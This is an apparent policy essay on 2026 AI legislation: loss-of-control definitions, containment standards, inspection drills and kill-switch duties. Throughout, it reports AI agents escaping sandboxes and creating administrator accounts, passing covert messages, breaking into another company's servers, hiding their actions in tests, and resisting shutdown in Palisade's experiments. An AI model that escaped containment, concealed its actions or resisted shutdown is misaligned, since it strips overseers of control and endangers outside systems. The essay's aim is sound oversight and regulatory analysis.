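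Read strictly, every open-weight model would fail the same test, even if it were harmless, because its developer cannot recall the copies. For example, the developer of a translation model that people run on their phones cannot shut it down, but that does not make the model dangerous. A definition based on intervention therefore also needs some measure of danger. The EU code supplies one indirectly by applying these duties to models that pose systemic risk.

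### Three cases

Applying each definition to the same cases shows how the definitions differ. The cases below are the July escape, a model that hides its actions during an internal test, and a coding model that follows its instructions and doubles the speed of its developer's AI research.

| Text and status | Test | July escape | Hidden actions in an internal test | Coding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
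| AI Kill Switch Act: introduced July 2026 | Harm or behavior | Probably, unless the testing exemption applies | No, because of the testing exemption | No |
| SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Harm or behavior | Possibly, as deception | Possibly, unless the test was looking for deception | No |
| EU code: voluntary, published July 2025 | Ability to intervene | Evidence of the risk | Evidence of the risk | A risk to assess |
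| S. 2938: introduced 2025 | Capability, plus a list of incidents to study | An incident to study | An incident to study | Only as a step toward superintelligence |
| UK draft: proposal as of September 2026 | Capability | Shows a precursor skill, not superintelligence | No, but ignoring it could show recklessness | Only if people do not approve each stage |
| S. 5493: unveiled September 2026 | Capability | Yes, the hacking trait | Only if it reveals a listed trait | Probably |

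The July escape fits these definitions less clearly than one would expect. SB 53's clauses about injury do not apply, so its classification under that law depends on whether the agents used deception against OpenAI. They created administrator accounts and passed messages through storage areas, which looks like evasion of controls, but leaving messages on a shared service is not obviously deceptive. The Kill Switch Act has another gap besides the testing exemption. It covers a company that makes "such technology" available to third parties, and a lawyer could argue that a prototype OpenAI never released was not such technology.

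S. 5493 and the British draft would have applied earlier, when the models learned to hack. S. 5493 would ban a model with that trait outright. The British draft would make it an offence to work deliberately toward a "material" improvement in a precursor skill, meaning one that a qualified evaluator would see as a meaningful increase. Neither text requires that a model escape. If they had been in force and OpenAI had obeyed them, the prototype presumably would not have existed in that form.

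The texts differ most on the coding model. The incident definitions, which are meant for accidents, don't cover it because it deceives nobody and has caused no harm. The EU code treats AI that creates or improves other AI as one source of loss-of-control risk, so a signatory would have to consider the model.

S. 5493 looks at the effect on speed. A doubling is arguably a great acceleration, though a court would have to decide. Under the British draft, speed is irrelevant. Automated research counts if the AI system determines or materially influences the objectives, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. A company could double its pace, or multiply it by ten, and stay outside the definition by having an employee approve every stage. Whether that employee understands what they are approving is another matter. A rule of this kind could easily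 produce the person Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned about, who is in the loop but has no real influence. (The definition of material autonomy also refers to its own subsection where it should refer to the previous one, a reminder that this is a draft.)

### What a testing exemption changes

The Kill Switch Act counts an event as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The exemption makes sense because testers try to make models misbehave, so a developer that tests hard will see more deception and sabotage than one that barely tests. If these findings counted as incidents, the most careful company would have the worst record.

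The July escape began in a test. ExploitGym measures hacking skill in a structured way, so the runs fit the ordinary meaning of "structured testing". Whether the exemption covers the break-in depends on how a court reads "outside". If the word refers to the purpose of the run, the whole episode counts as a test, including the part on Hugging Face's servers. If it refers to where the conduct happened, the exemption ended when the agents reached systems that were not part of the test.

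The bill's wording supports both readings. Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which probably excludes one that agents have left. But the exemption also covers "other" structured testing, which the bill neither defines nor requires to take place in a controlled environment. The drafters are unlikely to have considered this problem, since they wrote the text before anyone had disclosed the attack.

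The bill might have worked better in May. The first notes on OpenAI's message board came from a training run, which does not clearly count as testing. By about May 26, some copies had reached the internet and one OpenAI team had noticed. If the bill had been in force and covered the model, and a court had accepted that getting online without permission was a loss-of-control scenario, the 15-day deadline would have expired around June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. This relies on many assumptions, but it shows how much can depend on whether a company calls a run training, testing or use.

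SB 53's exemption is much narrower. It applies only to the clause on deception, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The July runs would not qualify, because a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception of the developer. For the hidden actions, a deliberate test for deception would be exempt, but a coding test in which the model unexpectedly hid what it had done would not. This distinction is sensible because the unexpected finding is the one that provides new information.

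The British draft instead uses tests as evidence. Its definitions contain no testing exemption, and a court deciding whether somebody was reckless must consider any failure to act on warnings or test results. This could encourage companies to avoid learning about dangers. The draft counters this by also making it relevant whether the risk was foreseeable, so ignorance would not be a reliable defence.

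The Kill Switch Act is difficult partly because it uses one definition of a covered incident for two purposes. A covered incident requires a confidential report, which is a small burden on the company, and also permits an emergency order to shut a system down, which could do great harm to the company and its customers. The definition should therefore be broader for reports than for orders. SB 53's exemption would be a reasonable model for reports, while the exemption for emergency orders could apply as long as all effects stay inside the test environment. The July break-in would then require a report and permit an order, and a model caught hiding its actions in a sealed test would at most require a report.

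### Late triggers, nuclear thresholds and fuzzy terms

Katalina Hernandez, who writes on AI governance, argues that a ban defined by the outcome it is meant to prevent comes too late, and that it needs thresholds like those in nuclear treaties. The British definition of superintelligence shows the difficulty. To prove the offence of operating such a system, a prosecutor would have to show that it can render the police ineffective, but the police may not be able to seize a system that can do this.

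Nuclear rules restrict steps well short of a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a bomb could be made. The 2015 agreement with Iran capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, while weapons typically need about 90%. Inspectors could measure enrichment without judging Iran's intentions, and the gap between the two levels gave other governments time to react.

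An AI law could set thresholds for computing power or for scores in tests of hacking and research skill, much as nuclear rules set thresholds for plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous today as they were in 1980, but the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls as methods improve, so a fixed limit becomes more permissive every year. Test scores have no natural unit, and developers can train a model to score low as well as high. Nuclear thresholds also rest on decades of physics, while nobody knows at what score a model becomes hard to control.

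One reply to Hernandez is that laws often use vague terms, which courts and regulators define over many cases. Drivers have to take reasonable care, and American competition law has prohibited agreements in restraint of trade since 1890 without a formula for identifying them. Even in criminal law, a 1986 US statute punishes the sale of drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones. This is a good reply to the claim that a superintelligence ban is meaningless without a number, but a poor one to the claim that the ban comes too late. Courts learn from cases, and there might not be a second case after a superintelligence had defeated human authorities.

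The two approaches can also work together. Under the British draft, regulations could set thresholds or indicators that count as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement in a precursor skill. Companies could monitor these measures, and a court could still reach a different conclusion. Ministers would have to review the reasoning behind the required precautions at least every six months. The Kill Switch Act is less flexible about what counts as a covered incident. Only Congress could change that definition, although the government would update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year.

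Any threshold is a measurable proxy for what a law is meant to address, and the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, has worked on rules whose proxies miss their purpose. These definitions contain many proxies that could do the same. SB 53 uses injury as a proxy for loss of control, and the British draft uses human approval as a proxy for human understanding. The Kill Switch Act uses money as a proxy for danger, covering systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing price of cloud computing. If that price halves, a model that was at $150 million drops to $75 million and is no longer covered, even though the model hasn't changed.

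A proxy that misses its purpose by accident is a drafting problem. The problem gets worse once companies aim to satisfy the proxy, because a developer can hire people to click "approve" much faster than it can make research safe. It helps if the law states the purpose next to the proxy and lets a regulator look past the proxy when satisfying it doesn't serve the purpose. But this makes companies less certain of what the law requires, which matters more when the penalty is prison than when it is a fine.

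### Does "could lead to" reach present models?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason on November 19 that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would criminalise present AI for what future AI might do. Schlangen based the argument on the bill's phrase "could lead to" and two other provisions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one precursor characteristic, inside a company or outside it, and would apply criminal penalties to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Schlangen added that the sponsors' announcement described present models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI".

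The claim that the definition covers existing AI models is mostly right, but the phrase "could lead to" is not the main reason. If the six characteristics are a complete list, the phrase adds little, because a system must still display one of them. If they are only examples, the phrase becomes the test and could cover almost any progress in AI. Under either reading, the hacking characteristic is enough to cover existing models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is commercially available and took part in the July attack.

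The research trait is more debatable. Schlangen cites an estimate by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research. On that estimate, the use of AI alone raised the pace to between 1.5 and 2 times the earlier rate. Schlangen concedes that people could dispute whether this is "greatly" accelerating research, but argues that "automate" needs no such qualification. This goes a little too far, because automating "the process" of research could mean all of it, from choosing the question to checking the result, and a model that writes code under direction does only part of that. A court would start from the text of the bill, even though a prosecutor would quote the sponsors' announcement.

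In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This standard is lower than knowledge, and it matters more for people less directly involved in development than for the largest companies. A frontier developer that measures its models' hacking skill and research output knows what they can do, so a prosecutor could often prove knowledge anyway. That may not be true of an investor who funded a laboratory after reading a worrying test report, or of someone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model with a listed trait. The maximum sentence of 20 years looks very harsh for someone who keeps such a copy.

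Open-ended definitions also raise a constitutional problem. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing rule about crimes that presented "a serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine the typical form of a crime and then estimate how dangerous it was. The Court did not object to laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A definition based on a trait that testers can observe is therefore safer than one based on what "could lead to" superintelligence, which is much closer to the rule the Court rejected.

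Sanders and Casar could reply that they mean their bill to cover present models. It would also pause advanced AI development, and the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised hacking, which makes sense only if some models already have them. That position is coherent, but voters who support banning a future superintelligence may not support restricting present models. Dropping "could lead to" and giving each trait a threshold would be more honest and easier to defend in court.

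The British draft is similarly broad, but it relies on a presumption and a wide definition of recklessness. If somebody's work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The person is then reckless if they failed to give the risk due consideration, or went ahead despite it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have. Recklessness in English criminal law ordinarily requires the defendant to have been aware of the risk. Under this draft, a developer who had never thought about superintelligence could commit an offence that carries up to life in prison.

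## Rules on keeping AI systems contained during training and testing

A containment duty requires a developer to build specified barriers before anything goes wrong, so it applies earlier than the incident definitions. The United States has almost no such duties yet. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights and manage the risks of internal use, but lets them choose the barriers. OpenAI has described its current voluntary barriers in some detail. The most direct proposal in Congress is Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act, which was still only a plan in late September.

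### The Human Control Over AI Act

As of September 29, 2026, Khanna had announced the bill but not introduced it, and its text was not public. Khanna had given CNBC a summary, and Stan, who described the plan in detail for The Next Web, had not seen the bill. The bill's wording could therefore change much of what follows.

Besides its ban on self-improving models, the bill would forbid models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and the new agency approves the activity.

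The clause on containment controls is harder to apply than it sounds. The July agents created administrator accounts inside OpenAI, and a court could reasonably treat that as changing containment controls. But developers also want AI systems to maintain the barriers around other AI systems. OpenAI predicts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If a security model finds and closes a hole in a sandbox that holds another copy of the same model, it is unclear whether it has changed its own containment. The bill needs to settle this question, because regulators should want such holes closed.

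The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license the training and deployment of their models, audit frontier models, write safety rules and regulate the advanced chips the companies use. It would also set standards for sandboxes, kill switches and air gaps (keeping a computer disconnected from all outside networks), and add controls to stop models from escaping onto the internet. Leaving the technical detail to an agency is sensible because a statute is slow to amend, but it means nobody can yet tell how strict the containment rules would be.

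Each frontier lab would also have resident auditors, independent of the company, who answer directly to the agency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly has resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The auditors would be of little use without access to the lab's monitoring system. An auditor at OpenAI in May who saw the same alerts as the staff could have told the agency about the agents' message board two months before the attack.

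Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, and so would people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. The rule needs an exception for testing, because evaluators routinely switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do. It also needs to cover failures to install safeguards. Nobody had to disable OpenAI's monitors in July, because they had never covered those tests. The US Clean Air Act handles this better by punishing people who knowingly tamper with a required pollution monitor or knowingly fail to install one. Neither approach would cover the decision in June to let the test continue. That is probably right, since engineers who could go to prison for misjudging an alert would have a strong reason not to write anything down.

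Beyond containment, the bill would require companies to have extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, and would make deploying an AI model that destroys civilian populations a crime against humanity. It also calls for the administration to pursue enforceable international agreements and export controls aimed at China and other adversaries. Khanna based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, and said he had not built it around AI executives' requests.

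### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The company cited the July incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. It had already tightened its sandboxes and added network controls so that breaking into one workload or service would not by itself give a model access to the internet.

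A month later, on September 20, an agent working on a training task that involved searching got online through a gap in the network filtering and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, as covered by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitors detected the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the same figure, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the kill switch failed. The harm seems to have been slight, but OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

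OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, says that frontier training now runs with no live internet access. Each workload runs in a sandbox with few permissions, inside a virtual machine that separates it from the underlying computer, on a cluster whose outer boundary blocks the internet. If monitors detect that a model has got online anyway, the system pages security staff and stops the job automatically. Staff can also stop jobs through a central system. OpenAI's *Control Room* says this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The central system works where the models run, so it doesn't depend on researchers remembering to build a stop function into each experiment.

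OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break out, working in groups. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, reports that these models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that engineers had isolated from each other. It is good that OpenAI's own testing found these problems, but it found them after a summer spent hardening the environment, which suggests that a single inspection would not have been enough.

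The strictest barriers apply only to research. Once OpenAI lets its staff use a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and requires tests of the model's behavior and a safety review before allowing it. A containment law would need to specify what a developer must show before a model leaves the contained environment. Otherwise a company could avoid the containment requirement by declaring the research phase over.

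OpenAI has asked for some of this to become law. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that governments or the industry should require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A month later, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require developers to "secure the systems they control", a requirement so general that developers would find it difficult to violate.

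### What an inspector could check

If a rule requires only that a company "secure the system," an inspector can read the company's policies but has no set way to check whether the company follows them. A more useful rule would divide containment into layers and specify a test for each.

For network isolation, the rule could require that no route leads from a training environment to the internet and that no single fault can open one. The second requirement matters more, given what happened in July and September. To test it, an inspector can ask engineers to switch off one barrier and then try to contact an outside server from inside the sandbox. If the message gets through, the developer was relying on that barrier alone. To test isolation between agents, the inspector can leave a marked file in one environment and look for it in the others.

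However, a regulator should be careful about requiring an air gap. OpenAI's training is offline, but Control Room still connects to every research workload that runs a model. A strict air gap would force the developer to move the monitoring and the halt system inside the gap, closer to the agents they are meant to restrain.

The next layer limits the tools an agent may use and its credentials, meaning passwords, access keys and other proofs of permission. Each agent should have only what its task needs, and only until the task ends. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, lists misused credentials among the problems OpenAI disclosed in September. An inspector can list every credential that can be reached from inside a sandbox and ask what each is for. Security teams also plant fake credentials that no legitimate program would use,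 so that any use sets off an alarm. An inspector could test the alarm by using one.

Protecting the weights matters because a copy outside the developer's network defeats every other layer of containment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* summarises the company's advice to encrypt unreleased weights in storage and in transit, require several people to approve sensitive actions, and restrict outgoing connections. Encryption gives limited protection because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. A limit on outgoing data is cruder but easier to verify. If the only outgoing connection carries 100 kilobytes per second, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 116 days, compared with about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second. An inspector can measure the connection's speed, then test the approval rule by asking one employee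 to try to copy a dummy file from the weight store without a second person's approval.

OpenAI's monitoring system runs detectors on a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text. The detectors pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. If an investigator reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing the monitoring covers, which is the first thing an inspector should ask for.

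The inspector could then insert a staged example of misbehavior and time how long the alert takes. Independence is harder to establish. At a minimum, neither the agents nor the team running the experiment should be able to edit the logs. An inspector can check this by trying to delete an entry. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July but not law as of December 4, would require developers to preserve forensic records, according to Rep. Lieu's office.

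A halt procedure needs a time limit, and when the clock starts matters a great deal. OpenAI's 35 seconds start with the decision to stop. At the average pace of the July intrusion, agents would take only a handful of actions in that time. In September, detection took up to 15 minutes, and a person began the review 3 minutes later. If the 30-minute rule had applied, the job should have paused after about 48 minutes, but it took roughly three times as long. A law that timed only the last step could treat a company as fully compliant even if it spent two hours debating whether to stop.

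An inspector should therefore run the drill unannounced and time it from the staged breach. Control Room should also stop all model output if Control Room itself fails, and an inspector can test that by disconnecting it. Engineers may not enjoy this, but it is better to learn the answer on a quiet afternoon. The drill should include any ordinary programs the agents have started on other machines, since those can keep running after the model goes silent. (Who may order a shutdown is a separate question.)

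Finally, the developer should have to notify anyone whose systems its models have entered. In July, Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and did not know whom to contact. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models accessed real organisations during evaluations, so other victims could be in the same position. OpenAI has since started a new internal process for reporting safety problems, which Fried and Sabin (2026) covered in September in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee may propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. The policy is decent, but it leaves the company to decide what to disclose about its own incidents. An inspector could compare records of outgoing connections with the notices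 the company sent, and ask about any outside system that appears in only one of them.

### What the Zero Energy test means for a fixed standard

A test result from December 1, 2026 is a good reason for a legislature not to write all of these layers into a statute as fixed technical requirements. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Experts had reviewed the network's security design, and it had no deliberately planted way in.

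GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve attempts is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% under these conditions would succeed on all 12 less than one time in twenty.

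*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". If specialists misjudged how long their own network would last, a legislative committee is unlikely to do better. The news site gentic.news reports that between November 2025 and February 2026 the institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI hacking ability from 8 months to 4.7 months. Over a two-year rulemaking cycle, ability would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster rate. The exact multiples are uncertain, but the gap shows how quickly a fixed requirement could go out of date.

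A better standard would specify a result. The developer would have to show that its strongest available model, run with safeguards off and a stated budget, cannot escape its container. This requirement would become stricter as models improve. OpenAI's continual testing already resembles this approach. However, the model in training may become stronger than any model available to test its container. A regulator could compensate by giving the testers advantages that the trained model would lack, such as network diagrams, working credentials and a much larger budget.

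The conditions of the institute's test limit what it shows. Nobody was defending the network. Defenders might have cut the attack short, since the fastest run lasted more than five hours and OpenAI's monitors noticed the September agent within 15 minutes. But a model that expects defenders could act more quietly, so the test does not show whether they would have succeeded. A setup error also gave the models extra starting access, so the result does not show that they could have gained it themselves. This matters less for containment than for ordinary crime, because an agent in training already starts on its developer's machines. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the models.

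Zero Energy was also a simulation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved an "Elite" one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's cyber agency still judged the institute's result serious enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience.

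Failing the test is weaker evidence of what a model can do than passing it. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Zero Energy, yet it was one of the two models that escaped in July and broke into a real company. A regulator who used the test to decide which models need strong containment would not have required it for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Biosafety levels as a precedent

Not every model needs the strictest barriers, and laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have used graded containment for decades. In the United States, the four biosafety levels are federal guidance, but funding conditions make them binding on many laboratories, and separate regulations in force cover the most dangerous agents. In the United Kingdom, the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002, also in force, legally require containment measures for hazardous microbes. The last column below only illustrates how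 an AI law might copy graded containment.

| Level | Typical agent | Main barriers | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that do not make healthy adults ill | Open bench, handwashing | Ordinary sandbox |
| 2 | Salmonella | Restricted access, safety cabinets for some work | Limited credentials and protected logs |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Inward airflow, two sets of doors | Offline cluster, full monitoring, halt drills |
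| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply | Strict air gap, approval for each run |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* grades models in a similar way. It requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release it. Containment rules should also apply during development, since a rule tied to release would not have covered the July prototype, which OpenAI never planned to release.

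The first problem with the comparison to laboratories is that a developer may not know in advance which level of containment an AI system needs. Microbiologists usually know what a species does to people before they order a sample. OpenAI already had Astra workloads running when it concluded on August 7 that Astra might be Critical. Eleven days later, many of those workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them to stricter environments. Laboratories partly solve this problem by handling an unidentified sample at a higher level until they know what it is. An AI law could similarly set the level by the ability a developer expects at the end of a training run, with a margin for error.

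An AI containment certificate should expire when a more capable model arrives, even if its printed expiry date hasn't passed, because the new model may find a gap that the previous one missed. Engineers can certify the air filters in a virus lab once a year because viruses don't look for weaknesses in them and the threat barely changes.

Even a passive virus can escape containment through shared drains. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a high-containment site at Pirbright in England, and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that the likely route was leaking drains used by more than one laboratory. OpenAI's internal package service had much the same role in July, and inspectors in both fields would do well to start with whatever the contained areas share.

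The biggest difference is that a laboratory can sterilise its waste and keep its samples locked up indefinitely, while an AI developer has to read what its models produce, run some of the code they write and, if development succeeds, sell access to the model itself.

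## Rules on being able to shut an AI system down

A developer has to be able to stop an AI system when containment fails. OpenAI did so in July 2026, but no U.S. federal law required it to have that ability, and none did as of December 4, 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would create such a duty. The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on July 23, and it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, who had just won the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January.

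### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill covers any company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, offers that system to outsiders over the internet, and earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and other non-commercial uses.

If "such technology" means one particular model, the revenue condition would exclude a new model until at least the January after its release, because the model would have no revenue from the previous year. By then its developer may have replaced it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, could probably fix this in its yearly updates to the definitions, but it would be better to fix it in the bill.

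Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to require each covered company to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- cut off all its users
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that the company or the government has identified as risky
- shut the system down

The bill does not define "shut down". This is a shortcoming because OpenAI needed more than a week in July to find and stop every version of its prototype. The bill does not mention training in any of the four abilities or require anyone to test the shutdown mechanism. CISA's standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary and due 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rule.

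CISA would also have to consider a graded set of responses to evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident. A company could slow the model's output, limit its users or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the model, or move the work to a backup or an earlier version. A full shutdown would be the last resort.

The government's emergency power has a stricter condition, since the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter of the bill, described it more broadly than the text of the order power allows. In the announcement from Ted Lieu's office, he praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". A Secretary with good evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster would have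 to wait, find a smaller incident that had already happened, or ask the Attorney General to go to court over a violation of the Act.

One clause could weaken much of the rest of the section. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The clause applies to the whole section, including emergency orders, although the drafters presumably had paperwork and minor faults in mind. If the government ordered a shutdown, the switch did not work, and engineers repaired it four weeks later, the company could argue that it had complied with the law throughout.

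### One imagined order

Suppose the Act and its rules are in force, and a covered company sells an agent that schedules deliveries. An engineer discovers that copies of the agent have been hiding failed deliveries from the company's monitor. Nobody was testing the agent at the time, so this is a covered incident, even though the only harm so far is some late parcels. In the table, everyone uses all the time the bill allows, and the Secretary takes three days to act on the report.

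| Day | What happens | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company becomes aware of the concealment | The reporting period starts |
| 15 | The company reports it to Homeland Security | 15 days |
| 18 | The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then orders the company to suspend the agent | None |
| 18 | The company suspends the agent, preserves its weights and activity records, warns users and confirms that it has obeyed | "As soon as practicable" |
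| 20 | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| 25 | The Secretary rules on the request, or silence counts as a refusal | Five days after the request |
| 78 | Last day to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order | 60 days after the order |

The agent could be hiding things for 18 days before anyone outside the company intervened, while the intrusion into Hugging Face lasted only about two days. The Secretary could use subpoenas to investigate before the company reported, but would first have to hear of a possible problem from someone else. In a fast emergency, the company itself would have to use the shutdown switch, so the duty to have one probably matters more than the government's power to order its use.

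The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. If the incident is late parcels, the order should slow or suspend one product. Preserving the weights and records lets investigators study what went wrong and lets the company turn the agent back on if the order was a mistake. After the company confirms that it has obeyed, CISA must check, by inspecting the site if necessary.

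Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not pause the order. The bill doesn't require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer, so it could go to the appeals court on the first day and ask the judges to suspend the order while they consider it. If the company refused to obey, it would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $140 million by Day 25. Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. The government could impose either fine only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

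A company that earns $500 million a year from its models takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine of $20 million would be ruinous. One that earns $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine to stay open. For the largest developers, the more serious threat is that the Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce the order.

### SB 1047, Article 14 and Microsoft's draft code

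Two years earlier, California's legislature passed a shutdown rule in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant stopping training as well as every copy and derivative of the model that the developer controlled. The duty would have applied before training began, so unlike the Kill Switch Act it would have covered a prototype like the one that escaped in July. Developers would have described in their safety plans when they would carry out a shutdown, and the attorney general could have sued over violations, but the bill would not have let an official order a shutdown in an emergency.

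SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to know who their customers are and to be able to shut down resources being used to train an advanced model, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This is a useful backup if a developer cannot or will not act. The Kill Switch Act does not include a similar requirement.

Newsom accepted that California might need to act alone but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*. In his veto message, he also objected that the bill selected models by size and cost rather than by risk. The same objection applies equally to the Kill Switch Act, which uses a $100 million threshold. His demand for evidence is less persuasive than it was in 2024, because a model has since broken out of a test and into another company's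 systems.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, to design them so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The rule was written for these uses and does not address systems escaping human control. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, in most cases until as late as December 2027.

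Article 14 gives the stop button to the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital or bank. Pressing it stops that installation but leaves the underlying model running everywhere else. Article 14's phrase "safe state" is still valuable, because a surgical robot that loses power in the middle of an incision has stopped, but not safely. The Kill Switch Act only directs CISA to consider that kind of problem.

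Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, sets rules for the models themselves. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This is consistent with *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), in which Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, talks about putting human control ahead of maximum capability. The draft is voluntary, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. Whether training can make models reliably accept shutdown is an empirical question.

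### Whether models accept shutdown

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior. In the basic set-up, a model works through a series of simple maths problems and learns partway through that asking for the next one will cause its computer to shut down. Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models to measure how often they interfered with the shutdown in order to finish. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, even after an explicit instruction not to. The models that resisted included Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

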